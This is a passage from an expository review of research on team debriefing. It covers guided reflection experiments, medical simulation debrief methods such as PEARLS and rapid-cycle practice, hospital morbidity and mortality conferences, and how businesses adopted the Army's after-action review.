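
To trace the cause further, researchers have to assign some teams to reflect on their work, then measure the teams' mental models and performance. Psychologists call this kind of exercise guided reflexivity. It resembles a debrief but usually focuses more on reconsidering the team's strategy and less on establishing what happened.

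In *Getting groups to develop good strategies*, Gurtner, Semmer and Nägele (2007) studied 49 teams, each with a commander and two specialists, who watched simulated airspace and communicated by email. The teams worked seven 15-minute shifts over two meetings a week apart. At the start of the second meeting, some teams reflected on their work as a group, some had each member reflect alone, and the rest did neither. Reflection improved performance, partly by making members' mental models more similar and partly by leading teams to communicate their strategies and put them into practice.

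This study gives the most direct support for the idea that reflection works by aligning models, but it also found that individual reflection worked better than group reflection, although Gurtner and colleagues had expected the opposite. In the groups, commanders became less active and members spent more time on strategies too general to help. A team can easily agree to "communicate better," for example, because nobody would object. People who think alone first may bring more specific proposals, which they can then share with the team as they work. This result may not apply directly to a platoon that talks face to face with a trained facilitator, but it is a good reason to have everyone write down an answer before the discussion starts. The written answers would also give the facilitator a record of where people disagreed.

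Other experiments had similar results. In one, reflection seemed to improve the performance of decision-making teams by helping members first share a model of the team, then share a model of the task, and then adapt better. In *Mirror, Mirror*, Tesler, Mohammed and colleagues (2018) gave some teams important information as a story. The story, together with time to reflect on strategy, made members' models more similar. Through that similarity, the story improved performance more in teams that had guided reflection than in teams that did not.

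None of these analyses can show that similar mental models raised teams' scores, because the researchers controlled which teams reflected but not how similar their models became. If some teams took the exercise more seriously, their models might converge and their scores rise without one causing the other.

In *Virtual team performance*, Weger (2013) describes an experiment in which talking to one another was not enough to improve virtual teams' performance. Between two rounds of a game, some teams had a guided discussion of how they were working, while others discussed how to be more successful in their careers. The guided teams started lower but reached 68.4 percent in the second round, while the others stayed at about 63.8 percent. The form of team cognition that interested Weger was transactive memory, so the gain need not have come from members thinking alike.

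Recent work examines when reflection helps. *Directed but Reflecting* (2025) argues that guided reflection is particularly useful under directive leaders, because they do not encourage their teams to reflect on their own. It reports two experiments, one with 37 three-person teams of aspiring army officers in a battle simulation and the other with 77 teams of undergraduates. Its argument concerns performance over time, so it does not settle whether shared mental models explain the benefit. Gabelica and Popov (2026) said in a May conference talk that there was still limited evidence on which features of a post-simulation debrief best help a team learn. They are studying feedback from several sources and guided facilitation with video.

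Trainers could turn the tank company's crossing into a more demanding test by running it with many companies. They would debrief a random half of the companies and give the other half the same amount of time for ordinary preparation. Before the second attempt, they would ask each platoon leader separately what the covering position was for and what he would do if he could not reach it. They would then block the road for half of the companies in each group. If debriefs work mainly by giving people a shared and correct understanding, the debriefed companies should outperform the others most when the road is blocked, and the leaders' answers should predict which leaders find another position.

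## Timing, scripts and facilitators in medical debriefing

Medical teams debrief after simulations, in which they treat a mannequin or a virtual patient, and less often after real emergencies. Most of the research comes from simulation, because a trainer can give every team the same patient, set aside time for the discussion and then run the case again. Medical educators have developed several named methods for leading a debrief, so medicine is a good field for testing how much the method matters.

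### Four ways to lead the conversation

A team might practise on a mannequin that represents a child in shock. The doctor in charge says, "Can we get some adrenaline?" Two nurses each assume that the other is fetching it, and the child gets the drug two minutes late. *More Than 1 Way 2 Debrief*, a 2016 review by Sawyer and colleagues, examines how simulation educators run the discussion after such an exercise. Educators would approach the late adrenaline differently under each of four well-known methods.

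In plus/delta, the team lists what went well (plus) and what it would change (delta, the symbol for change). The facilitator might ask, "What would you do differently next time?" The method is quick and takes little training. But the nurses may not know that each was waiting for the other. Neither can then list the problem, and the team may settle for "communicate better".

Gather-analyse-summarise, or GAS, is closer to the Army's sequence of questions. *Effects of using a cognitive aid on content and feasibility of debriefings* (Freytag, Stroben and colleagues, 2021) describes how participants first report what they experienced and observed, then analyse particular moments, including errors and their causes, and finally summarise the discussion and set goals. In the gathering phase, the facilitator might ask, "What did each of you do after the doctor asked for adrenaline?" The two nurses'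 answers would probably reveal the problem.

In debriefing with good judgment, the facilitator says what she saw and what she thinks of it, then asks about the other person's reasoning. Educators call this advocacy-inquiry. She might say to a doctor, "You asked for adrenaline without saying who should get it. I was worried that each nurse would leave it to the other. What was going through your mind?" The doctor may answer that he was looking straight at one of the nurses and thought she knew he meant her. The facilitator is looking for this kind of assumption because it explains why his words seemed clear enough to him.

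The Army tells its facilitators not to say what was good or bad. By contrast, *Effective debriefings in the clinical setting* (Seelandt, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) lists the belief that debriefers must be neutral among the "myths" that discourage hospital staff from debriefing. A facilitator who states her concern openly doesn't have to keep asking questions until somebody guesses it, but a junior doctor may just agree with her.

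PEARLS, short for Promoting Excellence and Reflective Learning in Simulation, combines these techniques. It starts with people's reactions ("How are you feeling after that case?"), then moves to a short description, an analysis and a summary. During the analysis, the facilitator can use plus/delta to get the team's own assessment, advocacy-inquiry to explore a puzzling decision, or direct teaching if someone did not know a dose. The description is much less detailed than a fighter squadron's reconstruction of a flight. Grande and Kolbe (2026), in *How team debriefings can transform anaesthesia culture*, say that the description should only make sure everyone is discussing the same thing.

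### Reflection or repeated practice

There is little evidence for choosing among these methods. A 2014 review by Cheng and colleagues, *Debriefing for technology-enhanced simulation*, covered studies that combined simulation with debriefing. In *Effective Debriefing Tips for Simulation-based Medical Education*, Cheng describes the combination as effective but says the team found only a handful of studies that compared one way of debriefing with another. When a team both practises and debriefs, its improvement may come mostly from the practice. *Debriefing Methods for Simulation in Healthcare*, a 2024 review by Duff and colleagues, still starts from the complaint that educators have little empirical evidence to guide them.

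One of the larger comparisons tested reflection against rapid-cycle deliberate practice, which mostly does without it. In this method, the facilitator stops the team mid-case, corrects the error, and has the team go back and repeat the step until it gets it right. In the late adrenaline example, the facilitator would stop the doctor as soon as he made his request, tell him to name a nurse, and restart the case from just before the request.

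*A comparison of rapid cycle deliberate practice and traditional reflective debriefing* (Colman, Wiltrakis and colleagues, 2024) describes 28 workshops for 164 staff of a children's emergency department in Atlanta. Each team treated a simulated child who went from shock to cardiac arrest, spent 80 minutes on either rapid cycle practice or a reflective debrief using PEARLS, and then treated the same child again. The workshop's date determined which method a team got. The researchers expected reflection to improve knowledge more and repeated practice to improve teamwork more.

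Knowledge hardly changed, since both groups already scored about 90 percent on the first test. Teamwork improved a great deal in both groups. Ratings for directed communication, which was the doctor's problem in the adrenaline example, rose on a scale from 0 to 4 from 1.64 to 2.82 with reflection and from 1.30 to 3.27 with rapid cycles. Colman and colleagues concluded that neither method was meaningfully better.

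The researchers based their conclusion on both groups' gains passing the usual threshold for a "large" effect. They did not test the difference between the gains directly, so the result does not show that the methods work equally well. The rapid-cycle teams improved more on most of the items, but the facilitators and coaches who rated the teams knew which training each team had received, so their ratings may have favoured the method they expected to improve teamwork.

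The teams had also just practised the final case, so a doctor could do well on it by naming a nurse without understanding why his first request had failed. Colman and colleagues began the study partly because their hospital's teams seemed to improve in simulations but struggled to use the same skills consistently in real emergencies. Their results do not show which method would help with this problem.

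### What a script adds

A script gives the facilitator suggested wording or a list of topics. Freytag and colleagues tested one with 32 medical students in seven teams, who went through six simulated emergencies in one night. After each case, an advanced student led a ten-minute debrief using GAS. The facilitators of four teams also had a guideline listing six principles of teamwork and the behaviour to look for under each.

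Teams with the guideline covered a median of five of the six principles, compared with three for the others. This was expected, since the researchers had told the facilitators with the guideline to cover all six. Teamwork in the last case did not differ significantly between the groups, but with only seven teams and several statistical adjustments, the analysis could have detected only a very large difference.

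Facilitators without the guideline went back to the same topics more often, perhaps because they had run out of ideas, or perhaps because they had noticed the team repeating a mistake. If the team was repeating a mistake, a guideline that moved the facilitator on to a new principle would have made the debrief worse, as prepared slides sometimes did at Fort Polk. Freytag and colleagues suggest guidelines mainly for inexperienced facilitators and for everyday clinical work, where time is short. They also cite an experiment by Cheng and others in which teams learned more from scripted debriefs, though those teams practised almost the same scenario before and after.

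### Teams that debrief themselves

A team may not need a facilitator if a script can guide its debrief. In *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, Sohlin, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 12 pairs, each made up of a trainee doctor and a nurse, to two equal groups. An experienced debriefer led the discussions in one group, and the pairs in the other led their own. Each pair was to treat four virtual children and spend 20 minutes after each case on a debrief that followed a PEARLS script. The researchers tested the pairs on a mannequin before the training and again a month afterwards, but two of the facilitated pairs had dropped out by then because of illness.

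On a ten-point scale of teamwork, the facilitated pairs improved by 1.2 points and the self-guided pairs by 1.4. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 points in favour of self-guidance to 0.7 in favour of the facilitator. Since both groups improved by little more than a point, the trial was far too small to show that a facilitator makes no difference. It also had no group that trained without debriefing, and everyone had attended a lecture and a workshop first.

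Participants rated facilitated debriefs at 6.3 out of 7 for effectiveness and self-guided ones at 4.9. But the questionnaire for the self-guided pairs used "we" where the other used "the facilitator", so these pairs were rating their own skill and may have been modest about it.

Sohlin and colleagues also tried to measure whether the doctor and nurse understood the situation in the same way by asking them about the patient's vital signs, main problem and next treatment. They had to discard the answers because the patient's condition changed too quickly for them to judge reliably which were right. The trial therefore provides some evidence about how well the pairs worked together, but not about whether they shared an understanding of the case.

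A team that debriefs itself after treating real patients has even less time to work out what to ask. To help, a hospital in Zurich developed an app that recommends who should lead the debriefing, offers topics such as leadership or speaking up, and suggests questions for each phase. Seelandt and colleagues tried it with 22 anaesthesia staff. Teams of two or three put a patient under anaesthesia, debriefed with the app for about 12 minutes, and then did the same for another patient. Observers' average rating of teamwork rose from 4.27 to 4.66, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.033).

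The pilot had no comparison teams working without the app, and a team that has just anaesthetised one patient together may do better with the next one anyway. Seelandt and colleagues also report that teams did better when their senior physicians made more reflective remarks, but this result is based on eight physicians and fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.061). The pilot does show that staff can hold a structured debrief between two routine cases if another team takes over their work, as one did here.

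### Hot and cold debriefs

A hot debrief takes place immediately after the event, and a cold one hours to weeks later. Grande and Kolbe recommend hot debriefs for sharing first impressions and recalling facts, and cold ones for more structured reflection and for problems in the wider system. As in the Army, an immediate debrief leaves little time to prepare the data. People may also be upset straight after a cardiac arrest.

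Edelson, Litzinger and colleagues (2008), in *Improving In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Process and Outcomes With Performance Debriefing*, tested cold debriefs at a university hospital in Chicago. The hospital's defibrillators recorded how fast and how deeply rescuers pressed on the patient's chest and how often they gave breaths. Once a week, six to ten trainee doctors and students met for 45 minutes to review two to four of the previous week's arrests. One slide showed 20 seconds in which a rescuer pressed too lightly and did not respond when the defibrillator prompted deeper compressions, while the patient got too many breaths.

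The researchers compared 123 patients from the year of the debriefs with 101 from an earlier period. The defibrillator gave rescuers spoken and visual prompts in both periods, so the study compared prompts plus debriefs with prompts alone.

| | Before | With weekly debriefs |
|---|---|---|
| Average depth of compressions | 44 mm | 50 mm |
| Breaths per minute | 18 | 13 |
| Share of time without compressions | 20% | 13% |
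| Patients whose pulse returned for at least 20 minutes | 44.6% | 59.4% |
| Patients who survived to leave hospital | 8.9% | 7.4% |

Rescuers clearly did better, and more patients regained a pulse. Survival to discharge did not improve, but only about nine patients in each group survived that long, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Couper and colleagues' review, *Debriefing to improve outcomes from critical illness* (2013), included studies of either clinicians' performance or patients' outcomes, and the Chicago figures show why readers should consider the two separately.

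The debriefs may not explain all of the improvement. New international guidelines on resuscitation came out just before they began, and the sessions included some teaching. Among the trainees surveyed, the share who knew that the guidelines no longer called for a series of increasingly strong shocks rose from 38 to 93 percent over a month's rotation, but a lecture might have had the same effect. However, more of the arrests in the later period happened between July and September, when American hospitals have their newest doctors, and that difference worked against the debriefs.

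Recordings do not always help. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of simulation debriefing* (2014) found no practical difference in outcomes when video playback was added to instructor-led debriefs. Video may add little because the instructor has usually watched the simulation and can describe it, whereas nobody at a bedside can see that a compression is six millimetres too shallow. Edelson and colleagues did not run debriefs without the defibrillator data, so it is unclear how much the data contributed.

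Their sessions also differed from a hot debrief in that trainees discussed arrests other teams had handled, so the lessons reached people who had not been there. But a weekly meeting of trainee doctors could do little to settle what a particular nurse and doctor had each believed during an arrest.

### Why real emergencies go undiscussed

Imperio, Ireland and colleagues (2024) write in *Clinical team debriefing post-critical events* that guidelines from the American Heart Association and the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation emphasise debriefing after a cardiac arrest. Their own survey suggests that it often doesn't happen. Of 184 medical residents and students of medicine, nursing and respiratory therapy, 126 had attended a real arrest. Only 44 of these (35 percent) had a debrief after the most recent arrest, and about half had never had a debrief. The researchers distributed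 the survey through training programmes and word of mouth, so these figures may not represent trainees in general.

The respondents overwhelmingly thought that teams should debrief after an arrest. The main obstacles they named were lack of time and nobody more senior having started a debrief. Imperio and colleagues consider the worry about time partly a misconception, because the median debrief lasted six minutes. But those debriefs may have taken place because the team had time. After other arrests, the doctor may have had to see another patient and the nurse may have had to prepare the room. Sohlin and colleagues needed 12 meetings and 182 emails to arrange test sessions for just 12 pairs, which gives some idea of how hard it is to get the same hospital staff back together once they have left.

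The wait for someone senior should be easier to deal with. Close to half of the respondents thought the attending physician should start the debrief, and a similar share named the leader of the resuscitation team. If everyone expects one of these people to start it, and that person is busy or does not think of it, the team goes back to work without a debrief. A hospital could give the job to whoever keeps the written record during the arrest, with a short script to follow. Grande and Kolbe similarly suggest that nurses in operating theatres could lead short debriefs at the end of a case without much training.

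Six minutes is enough for the two nurses in the adrenaline example to discover that each was waiting for the other, but probably too short to find out why the drug cupboard was locked. A team could use the hot debrief to write down what each person thought was happening, and leave the rest for the cold debrief.

### Debriefing after trauma

Many hot debriefs also deal with feelings. In Imperio and colleagues' survey, 64 percent of respondents who had attended a debrief said their latest one included emotional processing. Hospital staff could therefore easily confuse a debrief for learning with the psychological debriefing that counsellors offer after trauma.

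Critical incident stress debriefing and PEARLS can look alike. In a stress debriefing, a trained leader takes a small group of colleagues through the facts of the event, their thoughts and reactions, and any symptoms they have had since. The leader then explains common reactions to trauma and ways to cope, and closes with a summary. PEARLS also moves from reactions and events to a summary, but its analysis covers the team's performance, such as why somebody gave a drug late, rather than symptoms such as poor sleep.

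Trials give little support to a single session of this kind. *A systematic scoping review on the evidence behind debriefing practices* (Evans, Burns and colleagues, 2023) cites a Cochrane systematic review, which concluded that psychological debriefing had no value in preventing post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In two trials, debriefing made symptoms worse. One proposed explanation is that debriefing makes people relive the event.

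Defenders reply that the method's inventor designed it for groups of emergency workers who had been through the same incident, whereas much of the research studied individual victims. Ancarani, Garijo Añaños and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Debriefing on the Mental Health of Rescue Teams*, addressed this by reviewing six trials with soldiers and rescue workers. One trial, in a Canadian ambulance service, enrolled only 18 people, none of whom received a formal debriefing.

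The other studies also give little support for the method. Among 952 peacekeepers, stress debriefing did not speed recovery compared with a stress management class or a survey alone. Among the most heavily exposed soldiers, those who were debriefed reported slightly fewer PTSD symptoms than those who took the class, but more problems with alcohol than either comparison group. In a trial with 67 firefighters, those who were debriefed drank less and reported a better quality of life, but showed no clear benefit for PTSD or distress. The opposite results for alcohol suggest that at least some of these effects are due to chance or local circumstances.

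Two programmes with different content did better. American soldiers with heavy combat exposure in Iraq reported fewer PTSD symptoms after Battlemind debriefing, a session about adjusting to life at home, than after ordinary stress education. Chinese military rescuers had fewer symptoms after a programme that included training in group cohesion than after traditional debriefing. These results justify further study of both programmes, but they do not show that talking through a traumatic event once with a counsellor protects anyone.

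Debriefs meant for learning may also have emotional effects, but Evans and colleagues note that researchers have very rarely considered them. It is therefore unclear whether a frank hot debrief after a child's death comforts the staff or adds to their distress. Until this is known, a facilitator can reasonably ask how people are and make sure that anyone who is struggling gets help later, without asking each person to describe the worst moment.

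## Reviewing deaths and complications in hospital conferences

Hospital doctors also review deaths and complications at a regular meeting called the morbidity and mortality conference. A debrief after a cardiac arrest brings together the people who treated the patient, whereas at a conference a doctor presents the case, often weeks later, to colleagues who mostly had no part in it. Like the weekly reviews of cardiac arrests in Chicago, the conference spreads lessons to people who were not there but does less to give the original team a shared account of what happened. The delay is another drawback, since Serou and colleagues found that tools such as debriefing helped people learn if they were used soon after the incident and led well.

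### From Codman's cards to a training requirement

In the early 1900s, Ernest Amory Codman, a surgeon at the Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, began to argue that hospitals should follow every patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked, and ask why if it had not. According to Donabedian (1989), in *The End Results of Health Care*, Codman wanted each patient to have a card recording the symptoms, diagnosis, treatment, complications and the result each year afterwards. A committee of trustees, administrators and doctors would investigate poor results.

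Codman also listed the possible causes of failure. Some lay with the surgeon, such as a lack of skill, judgement or diagnostic ability. Others were poor equipment, a patient who could not cooperate, an incurable disease, and accidents that nobody knew how to prevent. He applied the list to himself. When a woman died after a gallbladder operation, he wrote, "I made an error of skill of the most gross character" (Proto, 2015).

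Few colleagues wanted to join him. In January 1915 he ended a public meeting on hospital efficiency by showing a cartoon in which Boston's doctors grew rich on golden eggs from an ignorant public. The local medical society soon asked him to step down as chair of its surgical section.

*The evolution of the surgery morbidity and mortality conference* (Russell, 2025) credits the founding of the conference to the Anesthesia Mortality Committee, which the Philadelphia County Medical Society set up in 1935. Many accounts credit Codman instead, but he judged the results himself and addressed the public, whereas a conference is a discussion among peers. Anaesthetists volunteered their own cases to the committee, mostly deaths soon after surgery. Surgeons could come and comment but weren't expected to, and some doctors feared that their colleagues would think less of them. According to *Error in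 Medicine* (Liu, 2005), the committee looked for cases in which it suspected an error. By 1983, the body that accredits residencies, the programmes in which American doctors train after medical school, required all of them to hold a conference.

### One case, from selection to action plan

Suppose a woman has surgery for a broken hip, and nobody prescribes a drug to prevent blood clots. Nine days later she dies of a clot in her lung.

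Whether a conference discusses a patient's death depends first on who chooses the cases. In American surgery departments, the accreditation rules in force at the time of a 2003 study required a weekly review of all deaths and complications. At the three hospitals in *Analysis of Human Performance Deficiencies Associated With Surgical Adverse Events*, the meeting included a summary of every operation from the previous week, and senior trainees then presented the adverse events (harm resulting from medical care) in depth.

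Departments of internal medicine, which treat adults without surgery, have more choice over which cases to discuss. Orlander and Fincke (2003), in *Morbidity and Mortality Conference*, surveyed 295 American training programmes and found that 90 percent held a conference. Most met monthly and discussed no more than three patients, chosen largely because the outcome was unexpectedly bad or the case was instructive. The person who chooses the cases also varies. Steel, Janda and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review of Morbidity and Mortality meeting standardisation*, mention one department where the most senior surgical trainee chose them and another where administrators did.

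*Identifying the ‘real cause of death’* (Almdal, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows the rest of the procedure most clearly. Almdal, a Scandinavian doctor trained in obstetrics, sat in on nine reviews of women's deaths in pregnancy or childbirth at a Tanzanian teaching hospital. National guidelines call for such a review within seven days. A junior doctor presented the woman's history on slides. If another clinic had referred her, its staff sometimes presented their part. The chair then led a discussion of the medical cause, the contributing factors and whether the death was avoidable. The chair encouraged everyone to speak, but senior doctors did most of the talking and most people stayed silent.

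At the end, the junior doctor read out the official death report form, and the committee's secretary wrote an action plan on a screen everyone could see. For each gap in care, the plan listed what to do, who would do it and by when. The secretary sent both documents to the district and regional health offices. A regional administrator told Almdal that her office visited hospitals to check that they had carried out their plans.

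In the hip patient's case, such a plan might make the head pharmacist responsible for adding a question about clot prevention to the ward's admission form by the end of the month. If the plan only said "remind staff about clots," the regional office would have nothing to check.

### How often doctors discussed errors as errors

Pierluissi, Fischer and colleagues (2003), in *Discussion of medical errors in morbidity and mortality conferences*, sent trained observers to conferences at four American teaching hospitals between July 2000 and April 2001. The observers, who were trainee doctors, listened to 332 case discussions and decided whether each involved an adverse event, whether an error had caused it, and whether anyone acknowledged the error.

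| | Internal medicine | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Cases observed | 100 | 232 |
| Time spent on a case | 34.1 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Share of time for invited speakers | 43.1% | 0% |
| Share of time for audience discussion | 15.2% | 36.6% |
| Cases with an adverse event | 37% | 72% |
| Cases in which an error caused an adverse event | 18% | 42% |
| Such errors that the meeting discussed as errors | 48% | 77% |
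| Errors that the meeting traced to a particular cause | 38% | 79% |

Surgeons spent a third as long on each case as medical departments did, but were much more likely to discuss the error in it. Someone who attended for a year would hear roughly 44 discussions of errors in surgery and seven in medicine, according to UCSF's *Study reviews discussion of medical errors at hospital conferences* (2003). The researchers suspected that the difference arose partly because surgeons had to present every death and complication. Medical departments could instead use the hour for a visiting expert to discuss a rare disease.

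The percentages for how medical departments handled errors are imprecise because they are based on only 21 errors. Physicians in those departments discussed ten of these as errors, and people from other specialties, such as radiologists or surgeons, had made four of the ten. The observers also relied on what they heard, so they probably didn't count mistakes that presenters left out, and even the surgeons' 77 percent may be too high.

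In both specialties, the doctors leading the discussion seldom acknowledged their own errors. Codman had put his in writing, but a trainee at these hospitals could attend conferences for months without hearing a senior doctor admit a mistake.

### What the choice of case leaves out

A conference usually starts from a bad outcome. Bernstein (2016), an orthopaedic surgeon, points out that a surgeon can forget to prevent clots many times before a patient gets one, and only that patient's case will come up. If 40 patients on the ward missed the drug in the same month as the woman with the broken hip, the doctors at the meeting would discuss only her case. They might blame her death on one doctor's lapse when the ward had no reliable way of ordering the drug. Conferences also miss harm that appears late, such as an artificial joint that loosens after several years, which Codman's yearly follow-up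 would have been more likely to catch.

*Guidelines for Essential Trauma Care* (2026) describes another way to look for such cases, called audit filters. Staff set standards of care in advance, then review the cases that fail to meet one. A filter for clot prevention would find all 41 patients, including the 40 who came to no harm. Even a good filter finds only the problems that someone thought to include, so it works best alongside reports from staff. Deveney's editorial (*Surgical M&M*) discusses a 2018 study that found little overlap between the cases surgeons brought to their conferences and those that official safety indicators picked up.

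Hindsight also distorts how conferences judge decisions. Suppose a surgeon sees a patient with stomach pain in the evening and decides to wait until morning rather than operate, and the patient's bowel ruptures overnight. Everyone at the conference knows about the rupture, so the evening's symptoms look like an obvious warning. Ten other patients may have had the same symptoms and felt better by morning, but nobody presents those cases. The department may then decide to operate sooner and perform unnecessary operations.

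It is unclear how much hindsight distorts real conferences. As a simple precaution, the presenter could stop at the evening examination and ask everyone to write down what they would do next, before hearing how the case ended. The answers would show whether waiting was an unusual choice. The presenter could also say what happened to similar patients whose surgeons waited.

### Seniority and blame

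The Tanzanian reviews show how rank can affect the conclusion as well as the discussion. Many of the women had come from smaller clinics, and the reviews tended to hold staff there responsible. Senior doctors at the hospital could easily see that a clinic had referred a woman late. They had less reason to ask whether it had an ambulance or enough staff that night, and the people who knew were their juniors or guests at the meeting. Almdal and colleagues conclude that the focus on individual error hid these constraints. The form made this worse by requiring staff to fit each death into fixed categories.

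American surgical conferences have their own tradition of blame. The sociologist Charles Bosk, whose work Russell describes, saw them as places where surgeons confessed publicly and asked their colleagues for forgiveness. Those who refused could be excluded. Confessing teaches trainees to take responsibility, but it can also end the inquiry too early. If the surgeon says he should have prescribed the drug and his colleagues accept the apology, they may never ask why the pharmacist and the nurses did not notice either.

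In one study that Steel and colleagues reviewed, participants liked meetings that hid people's names, but anonymity did not shift the discussion's focus from individuals to systems. In a small department, the audience can often guess who operated anyway.

### Attempts to improve the conference

In 2000 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, published *To Err Is Human*, which estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. The report urged hospitals to look for the faulty conditions behind individual mistakes, and many conferences have since shifted their focus toward these conditions.

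Some surgeons worry that the shift toward examining hospital systems has gone too far. In an earlier article, *Improving surgery*, Russell accepts that this shift has exposed real flaws in how hospitals work, but notes that it makes the surgeon a "crew member" rather than the captain. His concern is fair where a surgeon lacked skill, since changes such as a new admission form will not improve the surgeon's technique. A conference can consider both the surgeon's skill and the hospital's systems, as Codman did in his list of causes.

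Reformers have also tried to make presentations more consistent. The Royal College of Surgeons of England recommends that presenters cover the situation, its background, their assessment and their recommendation, according to *Learning from orthopaedic complications and adverse events in a district general hospital*. One surgical department in Steel and colleagues' review identified adverse events better once its conferences had a defined structure. At the University of Michigan, Dermody, Thorne and Morrison (2025), in *Improving the quality of surgical morbidity and mortality conference*, introduced a standard template and assessed presentation quality on eight points before and after. Clearer presentations probably help the audience, but presentation scores do not measure whether later patients got better care.

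Another reform is to invite everyone who took part in the patient's care. This reform matters most for shared understanding, because a nurse can explain what she thought the surgeon had ordered. But Werthman and Steen (2025), in *Design of a Nursing Morbidity and Mortality Conference*, report that most burn centres include nurses little or not at all, even when a case involves nursing errors. Their remedy was a case conference at which nurses present to several professions. The evidence for meetings that mix professions is tentative. Samost-Williams, Rosen and Hannenberg (2023), in *Perioperative team-based morbidity and mortality conferences*, found possible benefits for teaching and patient safety, which they propose for further study.

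Follow-up has often been the weakest part of these conferences. *An innovative resident-driven mortality case review curriculum* cites a survey in which only half of American internal medicine programmes had a process for following up the errors they identified. Part of the reason may be that trainees can learn from a conference even if the hospital changes nothing afterwards. In *Morbidity and Mortality Conference in Emergency Medicine Residencies*, Aaronson, Wittels and colleagues (2015) asked 151 programme directors for their conference's main objective. Thirty-five percent named discussing adverse outcomes, and 31 percent named identifying errors in the system.

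Safer Care Victoria (2024), an Australian state agency, tries to close this gap with templates for recording lessons, tracking actions and reporting regularly to the hospital's senior committees.

### Whether the conferences change care

*Assessment of maternal and perinatal death surveillance and response (MPDSR) implementation*, a 2026 survey from another part of Tanzania, found that 90.9 percent of hospitals and 79.3 percent of health centres could show that a review had led to a concrete change. This is encouraging, especially compared with the American figures on follow-up, but a hospital needed only one example to be counted, and a change in procedure may not prevent any deaths.

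*Mortality impact of implementing maternal perinatal deaths surveillance and response* (2026) examined deaths in Namibian hospitals that combined death reviews with a programme to improve care. Afterwards, the maternal death rate in these hospitals fell by 33 percent, and the number of deaths fell from 17 to eight. The researchers report that the drop was statistically significant, but it is based on 25 deaths. Staff also received training and follow-up sessions, so the reviews may account for only part of the drop.

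*Advancing learning health care systems with best practice meetings* (2026) describes meetings, held since 2018, in which doctors from different hospitals in the Netherlands discuss why their outcomes differ and what to do about it. *The impact of best practice meetings on clinical outcomes*, a review of 27 articles published before 2026, reports positive trends in clinical processes (83.3 percent) far more often than in complications (29.2 percent) or deaths (8.3 percent). Deaths are harder to change and too rare in many studies to measure well, so the low figure does not mean the meetings failed. Because the meetings start from the results of many patients, doctors are less likely to mistake one unlucky case for a pattern than they are in a single conference.

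The evidence for ordinary conferences is thinner. Steel and colleagues reviewed 16 studies, 13 of which were surveys, mainly of people who ran or attended the meetings, and concluded that there was too little evidence to say how best to run one. Their review excluded studies of clinical outcomes, so it could not show whether conferences reduce deaths, although they mention controlled studies with weak methods that found decreases in complications and deaths. *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* (2023) explains that better evidence is hard to get because a hospital's death rate depends on so much else that researchers cannot isolate the effect of one meeting. They could learn more from a narrower measure. After the hip case, for instance, they could count how many patients received the clot-preventing drug in the following months and compare the ward with others that had not discussed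 the case.

### Legal protection and the patient's right to know

In the United States, the law prevents people from using discussions at these conferences to support a malpractice claim, though the details vary by state. Without such protection, a plaintiff could use a surgeon's admission that he forgot to give a drug against him in court, and his lawyer would probably advise him to say nothing at the conference.

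The objection to this legal protection is that the hospital may learn why a patient died while her family does not. The usual reply is that the law protects only the discussion, and the facts remain available elsewhere. The hip patient's family can still obtain her medical records, which would show that nobody prescribed the drug, and their lawyer can question the surgeon. If he had kept quiet at the conference, the family would know no more, and future patients would be less safe.

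This reply is convincing for facts in the records but weaker for the reasons behind them. It would not be in the records that the surgeon and the ward doctor each thought the other had prescribed the drug, and this may come out only at the conference. Families also cannot count on doctors to tell them. In a survey that Liu cites, 76 percent of trainees in internal medicine had not discussed their most significant mistake of the past year with the patient or family.

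Legal protection does not guarantee frankness among colleagues either. The law already protected the conferences that Pierluissi and colleagues observed, yet the medical departments discussed fewer than half of their errors as errors. Because this protection keeps some information from families, a hospital should tell them what it can in other ways. It can tell the hip patient's family that two doctors each relied on the other and that the admission form now includes a question about the drug, without releasing a record of who said what. In the 2026 Tanzanian survey, 63.6 percent of hospitals passed the recommendations from their reviews on to the communities where the dead had lived.

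## Why companies adopted the review and often let it fade

A lesson from a review is of little use until somebody acts on it. Garvin describes how American soldiers in Haiti applied theirs while collecting guns from suspected rebel strongholds. They had little success at first. In a review, they observed that local people were frightened of the military police's German Shepherds, so in the next town they put the dogs in front, and people were more compliant. In the next review, they noted that they had met no women during their searches. One unit then put a woman in command and made a point of acknowledging her authority, which helped further. After a third review, they stopped confronting people in the street, went from house to house, and collected even more guns.

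Because the towns differed, the soldiers could not be certain which of their ideas had worked, but they could try their latest idea in each new town. Companies that adopted the AAR often held the meeting without arranging a similar chance to test the ideas that came out of it.

### How the review reached business

Shell Oil may have been the first company to adopt the AAR. Darling and Parry (2004), in *Learning about Emergent Learning, Part 2*, say that Shell started using it in 1994, while the company was changing how it was governed. In a 2005 article with Joseph Moore, the same two consultants gave the date as 1998. Both accounts mention Gordon Sullivan, a retired general on Shell's board. The later date is easier to believe because Sullivan was the Army's chief of staff until 1995.

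Management writers also spread the idea. Garvin, a professor at Harvard Business School, recommended the AAR in a 2000 book on learning organisations. Peter Senge, who had popularised the term "learning organisation", founded the Society for Organizational Learning (SoL), whose members included DTE Energy, a Michigan power company. SoL reports that DTE's efforts to make learning part of daily work helped during the August 2003 blackout, which cut power to 50 million people, and that DTE's employees had come to expect an AAR. The CIA's *The Case for After Action Reports* also mentions BP, General Electric and the clothing company L.L. Bean, and says that many companies credit the Army.

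Former Army officers often introduced the review. Darling and Parry found them leading it in units of Fidelity, IBM, Harley-Davidson and Geerlings & Wade, a wine retailer. This probably helped the practice start, because these managers had seen it work. It may also have made the practice fragile, since their successors might never have attended a good review.

Shell's exploration group held an after-action review in 2001, partway through its annual planning. The planners depended on figures from the businesses, which often arrived incomplete. In the review, they found that they disagreed about how much of the missing work they should do, and that some had been duplicating or redoing one another's work. They adopted a scheduling tool that clarified roles and began holding short weekly videoconferences. Jim Tebbe, who promoted AARs at Shell and helped with this one, thought the discussion of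 roles would make the practical changes work.

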